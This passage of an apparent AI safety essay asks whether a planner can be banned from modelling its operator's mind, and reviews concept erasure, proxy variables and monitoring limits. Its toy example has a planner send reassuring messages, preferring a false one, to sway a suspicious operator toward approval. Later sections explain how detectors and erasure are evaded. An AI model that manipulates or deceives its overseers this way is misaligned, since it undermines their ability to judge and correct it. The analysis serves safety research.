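When a key arrives, the planner revises *b* by Bayes' rule. The revised probability that the operator was trusting, *r*, is 0.9b/x after an approval and 0.1b/(1 − x) after a rejection. Because the operator may then switch state, the new value of *b* is 0.1 + 0.8r.

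Now the designers ban *b*, along with any other variable that stands for the operator's state of mind. They leave *x* alone, because it is a forecast about a key and the planner can't compare plans without one. But *b* equals (x − 0.2)/0.7, and putting this into the updating rules makes *b* disappear:

after an approval, x′ = 0.27 + 0.72(x − 0.2)/x

after a rejection, x′ = 0.27 + 0.08(x − 0.2)/(1 − x)

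Each new forecast depends only on the previous forecast and the key pressed after it. The planner could arrive at these rules without ever using *b*, by fitting their constants to a long record of key presses.

The planner can also treat its own messages this way. Suppose that after a rejection it can send the operator a reassuring message, which has a 50% chance of making a suspicious operator trusting and no effect on a trusting one. In terms of the keyboard alone, the message changes the forecast from *x* to 0.45 + 0.5*x*. The table tracks the permitted number and, for comparison, the banned one.

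| What has happened | Banned variable *b* | Permitted forecast *x* |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| One rejection | 0.189 | 0.332 |
| Two rejections | 0.123 | 0.286 |
| One rejection, then the message | 0.594 | 0.616 |

Suppose an approval is worth 1 point and sending the message deducts 0.1. After the first rejection, the planner sends the message because doing so gains 0.284 points, which is more than the deduction. Looking one key ahead, it will send the message whenever *x* is below 0.7. This is the same policy as reassuring the operator whenever the probability that they are trusting falls below about 71%, but the planner's rule contains no reference to an operator.

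The planner's rule also ignores whether the message is true. Suppose an honest explanation has the effect just described, and a false one uses the same resources but works on a suspicious operator 60% of the time. The honest explanation raises the forecast from 0.332 to 0.616 and the false one raises it to 0.673, so the planner sends the false one.

When the penalty for sending the message is 0.1, the planner's behaviour depends little on tracking the operator. A planner with no memory, given only that 55% of decisions were approvals and that the message raised the figure to 72.5%, would send the message every time. If the penalty is 0.2, that planner never sends it, because the average gain of 0.175 is smaller than the penalty. A planner that follows *x* still sends it after the first rejection. So would one that stores only the last key, since over a long record approvals follow about 73%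 of approvals and 33% of rejections. In this example, then, even a very crude table of past responses is enough to target the operator at the right moment.

### Any hidden state can become a forecast

The step from *b* to *x* works for much larger models too. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) describes a way to model a changing system without using hidden states. The model keeps a list of predictions about "tests". Each prediction is the probability of a certain series of observations if the planner takes a certain series of actions. A small set of core tests is enough, because the probability of any other test is a weighted sum of theirs. In the operator example, the core tests are "the next key is approve" and "the next key is reject", with probabilities *x* and 1 − *x*. The probability of two approvals in a row is 0.99*x* − 0.144, or about 40% at the start.

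Singh and colleagues prove that if a model with *k* hidden states describes a system perfectly, then so does a model with at most *k* core tests. So if designers forbid a model that gives an operator fifty moods, a model made of at most fifty forecasts about keys can make the same predictions, and it needs no more numbers to describe the current situation. The reverse doesn't hold, because a few core tests can describe some systems that no finite set of hidden states can. An inspector who tries to translate a planner's keyboard model back into moods may therefore find that no finite list of moods fits it.

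Such models suit planning as well as passive prediction. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) stresses that the actions in a test are interventions, so the model predicts what would happen if the planner chose to take them, rather than what usually happens after them. A planner that had seen reassuring messages go only to operators who were already trusting could easily misjudge the messages' effect. To learn the rule 0.45 + 0.5x, it would need to try the message at different values of *x*, or find records of someone else doing so. Designers who can limit a planner's experiments on its operator can therefore slow this kind of learning, even if they can't recognise the model that results.

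### Why accurate predictors keep the same distinctions

An equivalent model can exist without a search finding it. But *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) proves the stronger result that every optimal predictor of a process must make the same underlying distinctions, whatever form its model takes.

They start from the fact that a predictor can't usually carry its whole history around, so it treats some histories as equivalent. As *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* puts it, every prediction method imposes a partition on the set of histories. Shalizi and Crutchfield place two histories, *h* and *h′*, in the same group exactly when

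P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every possible future

They call these groups causal states. In the operator example, *x* fixes the probability of every later series of keys, so two histories share a causal state exactly when they lead to the same *x*. The last key alone doesn't determine *x*. After a long run of approvals and then one rejection, *x* is about 0.53, but after a long run of rejections it is about 0.28.

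Shalizi and Crutchfield's first theorem is that causal states predict as well as the complete history. They also show that any other set of states that predicts equally well can only subdivide the causal states. It can't merge histories from two of them, because the merged group's forecast would average two different futures and be less accurate. So anyone who knows which state an optimal predictor is in can work out the causal state. If the predictor also uses as little memory as possible, its states match the causal states one for one, apart from histories with zero probability. Nayebi's result about agents with minimal memories has a similar form.

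Every optimal predictor of the keys contains enough information to work out *x*, and anyone who knows how often each mood leads to approval can then work out *b* from *x*. The designers who banned *b* therefore cannot have a planner that predicts the keys optimally from their history but contains no information about *b*.

However, the theorem assumes that the predictor knows the exact probabilities and uses only the process's own past, whereas a planner has other sources of information. Like the theorem by Richens and colleagues, it assumes a process whose statistics never change. It covers only processes that run by themselves, but a planner influences its operator. Shalizi and Crutchfield also point out that causal states are necessary for "the hardest job", predicting futures of every length. A predictor that looks only a few steps ahead can sometimes manage with fewer distinctions, and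 they say it is easy to invent tasks whose best solution ignores causal states completely.

The requirement of optimal prediction is probably the most useful gap for designers. A planner that tolerates some error can merge causal states, and Shalizi and Crutchfield leave open how accuracy falls as a model gets simpler. But a planner can lose a lot of detail and still have enough to steer, as the example of the planner that remembers only the last key shows.

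Some evidence suggests that trained networks approach this ideal. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes findings that both transformers, the networks behind current language models, and older recurrent networks internally represent the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to hidden states. Most of this work uses simple artificial data. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which a language model learned from text shaped by a hidden variable with eight states. The researchers could read a noisy version of the ideal observer's beliefs about that variable from the model's internal activity.

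A control model trained on the eight states just as often also did fairly well, because after enough text in one state it is easy to guess which state is active. The main model's R², a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, was about 0.08 higher. The researchers believe this advantage came from having learned how one state constrains the next. In the operator example, the corresponding fact is that a suspicious operator usually stays suspicious, which makes *x* worth updating from one key to the next.

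### Less than a mind, but enough to steer one

The theorem only requires a predictor to keep differences between histories that affect later keys. Suppose one operator is suspicious because of an unexplained cost and another because of a bad experience with a previous system. If both have the same probability of giving each response to every message, an optimal predictor can treat them as the same. It can also ignore an operator's childhood or tastes if these never affect a decision. So the model that comes back may represent only a very small part of a mind, possibly with a single number.

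A ban might keep a planner from building anything like a complete person and still leave it able to manipulate its operator. Yudkowsky's worry about mindcrime depends on the model containing enough detail to be conscious, and nothing about the number *x* suggests that it is conscious. The worry about manipulation depends only on whether the planner can use the model to work out which message leads to approval.

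The size of the returning model also depends on what the channel carries. An approval button transmits one bit at a time, so a predictor has few outcomes to distinguish. If the operator types instructions in ordinary language, nearly anything they know or remember could affect some later sentence, and predicting all those sentences would require a model that represents far more about the operator. Replacing free text with a few buttons reduces how much of a person must be modelled for accurate prediction, but it also makes the system harder to instruct.

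*Learning to Lie* (2025) offers some experimental support for the idea that steering people doesn't require a model built from psychological concepts. In the experiment, an AI assistant worked with 25 teams of people, behaving normally for ten rounds and then trying to damage their decisions for fifteen. It used a cognitive model based on earlier research against 12 of the teams and a machine-learning model trained on data against the other 13. Both sets of teams scored below the level their first ten rounds predicted, but the drop was statistically significant only for teams facing the machine-learning model, which also did significantly more harm than the cognitive model.

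The experiment shows that designers shouldn't judge how dangerous a model is by how much it looks like psychology. It had few teams and only one cognitive model, so it can't show that data-driven models are generally better at manipulation. Nobody had banned any models either, so there was no pressure to disguise one.

### Other descriptions of the same person

A keyboard forecast is one of many possible substitutes for a forbidden model. Suppose the designers ban models of particular people and list everyone who works on the system. The planner can still model "whoever runs this machine", a role it can learn about from every operator who has held it. It might learn that operators reject plans more often near the end of a shift and rarely question a cost that appeared in last month's report. When a new person takes over, the planner already has a reasonable first guess about how they will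 decide, which it can adjust as it observes their decisions.

The planner could also predict documents, such as the next email in a thread, without any component called "the sender". But what the sender writes depends on what they believe and want, so an accurate forecast has to reflect those things somehow. The planner could then choose between two explanations of a delay by predicting the replies to each and picking the one more likely to get "fine, go ahead".

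The model may also sit outside the part of the system the designers have restricted. For this reason, Arbital links the ban to wider limits on self-modification and on creating subagents, meaning other programs that act for the system. The freight planner might pay a commercial forecasting service to estimate how likely the operator is to approve a schedule. The planner itself would then hold only a percentage. This resembles the step in Yudkowsky's happiness story where the AI, forbidden to administer drugs, plans to build another machine to do it.

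The most general description is "an agent". A freight planner deals with pricing software, automated warehouses and rival delivery companies, so it has good reason to model systems that pursue goals. It might have a model that predicts what an agent will do from its goals, information and patience. If it fits those inputs to the record of key presses, it gets an agent that wants low costs, believes the last report left something out, and stops plans when its estimate of the missing amount becomes too high. The model would fit cautious auditing software just as well, and it may be less accurate than one made for humans, but the planner can still use it to decide what to put in the next report. The designers could forbid models of anything that pursues a goal, but then the planner couldn't predict the warehouse robots that load its lorries.

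## What happened when other systems were denied a variable they could use?

Nobody appears to have banned a capable planner from modelling minds and then checked what it built instead. The closest evidence comes from systems that were denied some other useful variable, such as an applicant's race or a customer's genes. Most of these systems don't plan, and none had an operator it could influence. But they show how often a forbidden variable can be inferred from the remaining data, and what happens when training continues under a ban.

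### Proxies for a forbidden fact

Many laws forbid insurers or employers from using facts such as race, sex, disability or genetic risk, even when those facts would improve their predictions. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that an AI under such a ban will find proxies, which are permitted facts that are useful because they reveal the forbidden one. They imagine a life insurer whose AI charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. The AI has no genetic data, but members are relatively likely to have a family history of these cancers, so membership predicts claims.

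Suppose that carriers of a genetic variant cost an insurer $400 a year more than other customers, and that half of a group's members are carriers but only 1% of everyone else. A pricing model without genetic data will estimate that members cost $400 × (0.50 − 0.01) = $196 more. If the insurer adds genetic data, membership no longer helps predict cost. Prince and Schwarcz use this loss of predictive power to distinguish a proxy from a coincidence. The surcharge on members would also fall mostly on African Americans, but membership probably isn't a proxy for race, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that already included race.

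The insurer need not intend this or know about it, since it only told the AI to predict claims. Prince and Schwarcz consider the result virtually inevitable when the forbidden trait carries predictive information that permitted data can't supply more directly. They also think that banning the obvious proxies achieves little, because the AI then finds less obvious ones. If an AI has 101 independent clues to a yes-or-no fact, and each is right only 60% of the time, a majority vote among them is right about 98% of the time. If regulators remove ten clues, the vote is still right about 97% of the time. Real clues overlap, so combining them helps less than this, but removing a few also lowers accuracy less than a regulator might expect.

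One remedy Prince and Schwarcz list is a statistical model that isolates what the permitted variables predict by themselves. In the example, the insurer would include genetic data while fitting the model, so that the effect of genes isn't attributed to membership, and then price every customer as if they had the average genetic risk. The insurer therefore has to collect the genetic data that it is not allowed to use in setting prices. The designers of a planner would likewise need records of what its operators believed, which are much harder to get than genetic test results.

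Prince and Schwarcz's example is hypothetical, but Karvonen and Marks measured something similar in language models that screen job applicants (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025). They added one line to anonymised résumés, listing membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The prompts included a description of the company and a warning against bias, which was worded in four different ways. The models still favoured applicants from the Black colleges. In this test and another with a very selective employer, interview rates for the two groups differed by up to 7.6 percentage points.

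College names also indicate prestige and region, so race may not explain the whole gap. A more important limitation for a comparison with planners is that nobody was rewarding these models for using race. The experiment shows that they could infer a missing fact from one line of text and act on it against instructions. It doesn't show that optimisation pushed them to do so.

A ban on using a fact is easier to enforce when the system can learn that fact from only one source. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five language models Japanese résumés that were identical except for a male or female name. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard the name and gender lowered the difference to 0.14, which was not a significant reduction. Using software to black out the names removed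 nearly all of the difference, which the design guaranteed because the two versions of each résumé were then the same. Real applications contain other clues, and Hoffstedde and colleagues cite work in which hobbies and languages brought bias back after redaction.

### Clues that nobody can list

Designers can only block the correlates they know about. Radiologists generally believed that they could not tell a patient's race from a scan, so they had no reason to think that a system reading scans could. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image models to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient from a group above a random patient outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The models reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87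 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and they also did well on data from other hospitals.

The researchers then tried to find out what the models were using:

| Possible explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | Predicts race with an AUC of only 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61, against 0.81 from the mammograms |
| Diagnoses | At most 0.61; the image models also did well on scans with no disease |
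| Age, sex, disease and body build together | At most 0.65 |
| Bone density | The models still reached about 0.95 without this information |
| One region of the image | A ninth of the image usually worked almost as well as all of it |

The models predicted race better than chance even from images of 4 × 4 pixels. They also did well on images filtered so heavily that people could no longer make out any anatomy. Gichoya and colleagues allow that many weak features together might explain the result, but they could not identify any that did. A regulator who wanted to ban the proxies for race in these images would therefore not know which features to ban.

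These models were trained to predict race, whereas a planner under a ban would be learning something else. A preprint of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), includes an experiment closer to that situation. The researchers trained a network only to detect disease in chest X-rays, then froze what it had learned and trained a new final layer to predict race from it. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. In a later study of mammograms, *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, networks first trained to estimate breast density reached AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83 when researchers adapted them to predict race. The results were similar whether or not the density training had included patients of different races. This suggests that the networks learned general image features that happen to reveal race, and not that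 race had helped them estimate density.

Both results show that a system can learn most of what it needs to identify a sensitive fact while learning an unrelated task. A planner that learns to forecast deliveries might learn some of what it needs to model its operator in the same way. However, neither result shows that a network used race in its diagnoses, and nobody had tried to keep race out.

Some kinds of data reveal much less. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from another institution. They were much less accurate at predicting race, and their performance on race transferred poorly between institutions. The researchers conclude that the models were relying on other differences between the patient groups. By contrast, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and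 colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Designers therefore have to test each channel, because they can't judge how much it reveals from how simple it looks. They may also be able to reduce what models detect by changing the training. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that image augmentation, which trains models on altered copies of the images, decreases AI detection of race.

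### Training against a detector

The experiment that most resembles a ban on a learning system is about tweets. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to turn each tweet into a list of numbers, from which a classifier had to judge its sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. At the same time, a second classifier, the adversary, tried to read the author's race, gender or age from the same numbers. The network's training minimised

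L(task) − λ · L(adversary)

where each L is a classifier's error and λ sets how strongly the training penalises the network for revealing the attribute. The network therefore scored best when the numbers helped with the task and told the adversary nothing.

By the adversary's own measure this worked, since its accuracy fell to around 50%, which is what guessing would give. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary and on the same data, to recover the attribute:

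| Task and attribute | New classifier's accuracy without an adversary | After training against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The training had removed part of the information and left the rest in a form that the current adversary could not detect. In terms of the penalty on forbidden models described earlier, the forbidden set contained only what the current detector could recognise. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, a higher λ and several adversaries at once, but no setting removed the attributes completely. Five adversaries reduced the recovery of race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, while ten prevented the network from learning the task at all.

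They also varied how useful the attribute was. The data behind the table was balanced, so knowing an author's race did not help to predict sentiment. In another version, each sentiment class contained mostly authors of one race, so race was a good predictor. With this unbalanced data, the new classifier's accuracy in detecting race rose from 64.5% to 73.5% without an adversary and from 56.0% to 60.6% with one. Penalising the network for revealing race therefore worked less well when race was more useful for predicting sentiment, as the argument about optimisation pressure implies. Unbalancing the data had a smaller effect for gender and age.

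This experiment applies better than the others to bans on modelling minds, because training pushed the network to satisfy the detector. But the network was tiny by current standards and did no planning, and recovery rates of 55% to 63% are modest. Elazar and Goldberg also found that the tweets that revealed their authors' traits tended to contain rarer words, on which the network had received little training. Some of the leaked information may therefore be what training had not yet removed, rather than what it had hidden.

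### Erasing a concept by formula

An adversary can check only for what it has learned to read, so other researchers looked for a guarantee. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear predictors, which add up weighted inputs, can learn nothing about a concept exactly when every group has the same average representation. If the average internal state for tweets by women equals the average for tweets by men, no linear predictor of gender can achieve a lower expected error than one that ignores its input, for any convex measure of error. Their method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the data:

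r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average and W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. P picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear predictors. Suppose a system stores 0 when its operator is trusting, and either +1 or −1, equally often, when the operator is suspicious. Both groups average 0, so the formula removes nothing. But squaring the number always gives 0 for a trusting operator and 1 for a suspicious one. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example with four points on a plane, which a curved boundary can still separate after erasure.

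*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to erase attributes such as smiling from four image models' representations of face photographs, then tested whether those attributes could still be recovered. On the data used for erasure, a linear predictor scored an AUC of exactly 0.5, which is chance level, as the theorem behind LEACE guarantees. On new photographs, a linear predictor reached about 0.54 to 0.55, and a small neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90. An auditor who ran only the first test would have certified an erasure that left most of the information in place.

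He and colleagues also proved that linear erasure runs into a conflict when the forbidden concept is associated with the task. They used chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the private fact was whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. About 88% of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, against 11% of the others. Let m₁ be the average representation of patients with a collapsed lung and m₀ the average for everyone else, and suppose that a tube makes no difference to the average within either group. The difference between the averages for patients with and without a tube is then

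(0.88m₁ + 0.12m₀) − (0.11m₁ + 0.89m₀) = 0.77(m₁ − m₀)

LEACE makes this difference zero, which requires m₁ to equal m₀. A linear predictor then can't detect a collapsed lung either. If the diagnosis is still detectable, some trace of the tube must remain among patients with the same diagnosis.

The same equation applies to the operator described earlier, who rejects 80% of plans when suspicious and 10% when trusting, and it gives an association of 0.70 instead of 0.77. Linear erasure can remove every linear trace of suspicion only if it also removes the system's linear forecast of rejections, which the system needs for planning.

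In the X-ray experiment, erasure with LEACE reduced a linear predictor's AUC for collapsed lungs from 0.91 to 0.73, but a neural network's only from 0.92 to 0.90. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 before erasure. LEACE therefore mainly weakened the simple models that doctors might legitimately use, and hindered a capable attacker relatively little. A variant by He and colleagues, which erases the concept separately within each diagnosis, restored most of the linear predictor's performance but did not stop nonlinear attackers either.

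*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls nonlinear erasure largely an open problem, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) says that earlier nonlinear methods offer limited guarantees of complete erasure. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a method designed to resist nonlinear adversaries and measures how much usefulness the representations lose. The loss is smaller for more capable models, whose representations separate concepts more cleanly. That is encouraging, since a ban on mind-models is meant for capable planners. Perfect erasure is also possible in some cases. In the four-point example, a different method maps the points of one group exactly onto those of the other, so no adversary can tell the groups apart.

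### Banning a name or a function

Lawmakers have long dealt with people who look for the nearest legal substitute for a banned practice. Yudkowsky points out that a profitable practice often returns after a ban in a form that barely complies with the law, though he considers people a poor analogy for algorithms.

Lawmakers have tried both narrow and broad bans on synthetic opioids. Authorities first controlled variants of fentanyl one at a time, and chemists altered the molecule to make new ones. In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration controlled fentanyl-related substances as a class, which it defined by five kinds of change to fentanyl's structure. China introduced its own class-wide control in May 2019. New fentanyl variants became much rarer, but nitazenes, a family of opioids with a different chemical structure, began to spread. According to the EU drugs agency's *European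 Drug Report 2024*, six of the seven new opioids that its early warning system first recorded in 2023 were nitazenes. Changes in the heroin supply may also have encouraged their spread, so these figures don't prove that the class-wide bans caused it.

The class-wide ban did much better than the list of individual drugs, but it still defined drugs by their chemical structure, while buyers wanted an effect. Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 instead bans the supply of almost anything that people take for its psychoactive effect, with exceptions such as alcohol and caffeine. A new molecule doesn't get round that definition, so sellers who carried on had to evade enforcement instead. A Home Office review in 2018 found that the Act had largely ended open sale in shops, but that some of the trade had moved to street dealers.

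A ban on "models of the operator's beliefs" names a specific thing, like the list of fentanyl variants. A broader ban could cover whatever lets a system steer a person by tracking their thoughts. That would be closer to the British law and share its weakness, which is that somebody still has to detect violations. The comparison is loose, since drug makers know about the law and deliberately work around it, and a training process does neither.

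### Bans that held

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop their models from using race, and largely succeeded. They compared a model's internal activity on texts that signalled a Black or a White person, and used the average difference as the model's direction for race. As the model read a résumé, they moved its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups, at every layer and every word. They did the same for gender. The difference in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and was usually below one. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

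The edit also worked on the college résumés, although the researchers had found the race direction using other signals, such as names. The models apparently converted different clues into much the same internal representation before acting on it. By blocking that representation, the researchers could deal with clues that nobody had listed, which is closer to banning a variable's function than banning the variable by name.

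Two other things made this ban easier to keep than a ban on mind-models would be. Knowing race did little or nothing to help the models do their assigned job, whereas a planner gains a great deal from predicting its operator. The models were also frozen, so nothing was searching for another way to represent race after the researchers blocked the first.

Belrose and colleagues give an idea of how much this second condition matters. They erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, which a linear classifier used to predict each person's profession. They measured bias as the gap between how often the classifier correctly identified men's and women's professions. After erasure, this gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier on the erased data, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, undoing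 about two thirds of the improvement. The theorem rules out the possibility that the classifier was detecting gender across the whole population. However, the result from He and colleagues suggests how the gap could return anyway, since differences between men and women can remain among people of the same profession.

In another experiment, Belrose and colleagues erased a concept that language models need, the part of speech of each word, from every layer of several frozen models. The prediction error of one model, LLaMA 7B, rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions made almost no difference. Without further training, the model could not replace the lost concept. Belrose and colleagues suggest building such erasure into training itself, but leave open whether a model trained this way would learn to get round it by storing the concept in a completely nonlinear form.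 The same question arises for a planner that keeps learning from its operator under a ban on mind-models.

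## Can a model of a person be recognised whatever it is called?

The researchers who erased race, gender or parts of speech knew what they were looking for and had labelled data to check whether they had found it. A planner's designers have no such labels for an operator's suspicion, and the planner may store information about that suspicion as a forecast about keys. The designers need a definition of a mind-model that applies however the model is described, and a test based on that definition.

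### Name, structure or function

The easiest definition covers any component that the system or its designers describe as a model of a person. A text search can enforce a ban based on this definition. It would find a variable called "operator's beliefs" but miss the number *x* from the keyboard example, even though *x* is a forecast of the next key press.

A structural definition forbids a kind of machinery, whatever it is called. One candidate is machinery that records what somebody believes separately from the facts and detects when the two differ. Psychologists test for this ability with false-belief stories. In one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look. Language models now solve many of these puzzles, so researchers can search them for the parts responsible.

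In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model has 1,920 attention heads, components that move information between words. They ran the model on pairs of closely matched prompts, copied one head's output from the first run into the second, and measured how far the answer shifted. One group of heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, detected that a character's belief was out of date. Another group, in later layers, retrieved the answer.

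Next, the researchers replaced the belief with a photograph taken before the object moved, and then with a Python variable copied before the original changed. Much the same heads mattered in all three cases. Across all heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with those for code and at 0.76 with those for photographs. They also took the change in internal activity that marks an outdated photograph and added it while the model was answering questions about beliefs. This moved the answers slightly more than adding the change taken from the belief stories. Transfer to code was weaker. There, the change taken from beliefs had 36% of the effect of the change taken from code.

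Disabling these heads might also stop a freight planner from noticing that yesterday's stock list is out of date. If a designer banned only machinery dedicated to beliefs, the heads would be allowed, and the model could still work out where Sally will look. Sahin and colleagues caution that other circuits might be specific to beliefs, and they used only simple stories with three plots. *Mechanist* (2026) does report "belief heads" in the small Pythia language models, and confirms their role by switching them off. This shows that the models need those heads to handle beliefs, but the heads may have other functions too.

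A definition by function forbids anything that lets a system predict a person more accurately than a set limit, however it works. In the keyboard example, a planner that always guesses "approve" is right 55% of the time. One that remembers only the last key is right about 70% of the time, and one that knew the operator's mood at each decision would be right 85% of the time. A limit of 75% permits the planner that remembers the last key, even though that planner could already send its reassuring message at the right moment. A limit of 60% would forbid that planner, and with it any use of the previous key press.

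An absolute limit also treats different operators inconsistently. If an operator approves 95% of all plans, a planner can reach 95% accuracy without modelling anyone. So it makes more sense to limit how much a component adds:

gain(M) = accuracy with M − accuracy without M

Since the designers worry more about the planner steering the operator than predicting the operator, they might prefer to limit how much a component can raise the planner's score by changing what the operator does. In the freight example, this would still let the planner recognise lenient days but would stop it from making the operator lenient every day. However, to measure how much of the score comes from changing the operator's behaviour, the designers would have to try different messages on real operators or on simulated ones, which would themselves be models of minds.

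The three definitions can disagree about every component, as these examples show:

| Component | By name | By structure | By function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A variable called "operator's beliefs" that never changes | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| The forecast *x* | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden, if the limit is low enough |
| A check for outdated stock lists | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |

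Only the definition by function forbids *x*, and it is also the hardest to test for.

### Why no test can be perfect

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Predicting the operator better than the limit allows is a property of this kind.

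The proof shows that a perfect test for mind-models could solve a problem known to be unsolvable. For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q and then, if Q finishes, forecasts the operator's responses with a known mind-model. If Q never finishes, the new program never forecasts anything. Applying the perfect test to the new program would therefore reveal whether Q finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

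The theorem doesn't apply to definitions based on names, or to structures that an inspector can find by reading the program. It also depends on allowing programs that may run for ever. If a planner has fixed memory and must answer within a fixed number of steps, testers could in principle try every possible input. In practice they could never finish, because there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible 1,000-word messages from a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

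The theorem applies to tests that must be right about every program. A test can avoid this limit by sometimes returning no verdict. Arbital's *Nonperson predicate* describes such a test for the problem of conscious simulations. It returns either "Don't know" or "Definitely not a person". It may often return "Don't know" for a harmless computation, but it never returns "Definitely not a person" for a person. Programmers already rely on similarly conservative tests. A type checker, which looks for certain errors before a program runs, rejects some programs that would have worked.

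A cautious test for mind-models might clear a component only if none of its inputs comes from people or anything they affect. If the designers could trace every input correctly, the test would never clear a mind-model built from observations of people, but it would also reject the freight planner's traffic model.

Rejecting everything would make such a test safe, so its value depends on how many harmless components it clears. According to Arbital, a behaviourist genie needs a test that covers every hypothesis the system might consider, resists loopholes and still clears enough acceptable computations. If the system can modify itself, the test must clear enough of them to build the whole AI. Having people check the doubtful cases may be impractical. In Arbital's example, a system tries to set up a new area of human modelling once a second, which would require 86,400 manual checks a day.

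Designers can combine several cautious tests and permit any component that passes at least one of them. This lets more harmless components through, but a single faulty test is enough to admit a model of a human mind.

Anyone checking for a model of a person also has to test components together. Suppose one component flips a fair coin and stores the result. A second stores whether the operator's mood is good or bad, but reverses the answer if the coin shows tails. Neither component alone reveals anything about the operator's mood, but together they reveal it exactly, so testing what each can predict on its own would miss the model.

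### Telling physics from people

If the test need not be perfect, the designers can choose a boundary that is easy to police. Ease of policing became Scott Garrabrant's main reason for taking a ban seriously. In a 2019 essay, Kumar and Garrabrant warned that modelling people and manipulating them are close together in the space of possible designs. Two years later, Garrabrant explained that the most important similarity was in what an overseer can observe. A system that models people honestly may be unlikely to start manipulating them, but an overseer might be unable to tell if it did.

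Garrabrant thought that, after perhaps twenty years of serious work, researchers might be able to distinguish a system having brilliant thoughts about physics from one thinking about people. But Garrabrant saw no hope of distinguishing a system that reasons about people to manipulate them from one that does so for a legitimate purpose. Designers should therefore consider forbidding all thinking about people, since that is the boundary they might be able to detect.

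Suppose a monitor scores every piece of reasoning, and the scores for each kind of reasoning follow a bell curve. If reasoning about people scores on average four standard deviations higher than reasoning about physics, a threshold that catches 95% of the reasoning about people wrongly flags about 1% of the reasoning about physics. If manipulative reasoning scores on average only one standard deviation higher than honest reasoning about people, a threshold that catches 95% of the manipulation also flags 74% of the honest reasoning, and operators would soon learn to ignore a monitor for manipulation with that many false alarms.

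Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who debated the idea with Garrabrant, agreed that honest and manipulative reasoning about people are harder to tell apart, but was much more optimistic about oversight.

The argument is most convincing for a system whose work barely involves people, such as one that solves equations. A system that plans freight has to forecast key presses, invoices and traffic, and reasoning about these falls between reasoning about physics and reasoning about people. The monitor would then produce intermediate scores, which would make the boundary harder to see. Reasoning about agents in general also falls in between. Garrabrant considered it worrying, though less so than reasoning about humans, and didn't know whether a very capable system could do without it.

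### Measuring information about people

Garrabrant suggested that a check for human modelling might resemble a check for mutual information between the system and human beings. If M is the system's internal state and H is some fact about people, their mutual information is

I(M; H) = Σ p(m, h) · log₂( p(m, h) / (p(m) · p(h)) )

where the sum covers every combination of a state *m* and a fact *h*. It is zero if learning one reveals nothing about the other. In the keyboard example, the operator's mood is trusting or suspicious equally often, so knowing it exactly amounts to 1 bit. A planner that stores only the last key has about 0.40 bits of information about the operator's mood at that moment. The measure doesn't depend on what the planner calls the stored key, which is the attraction of this approach.

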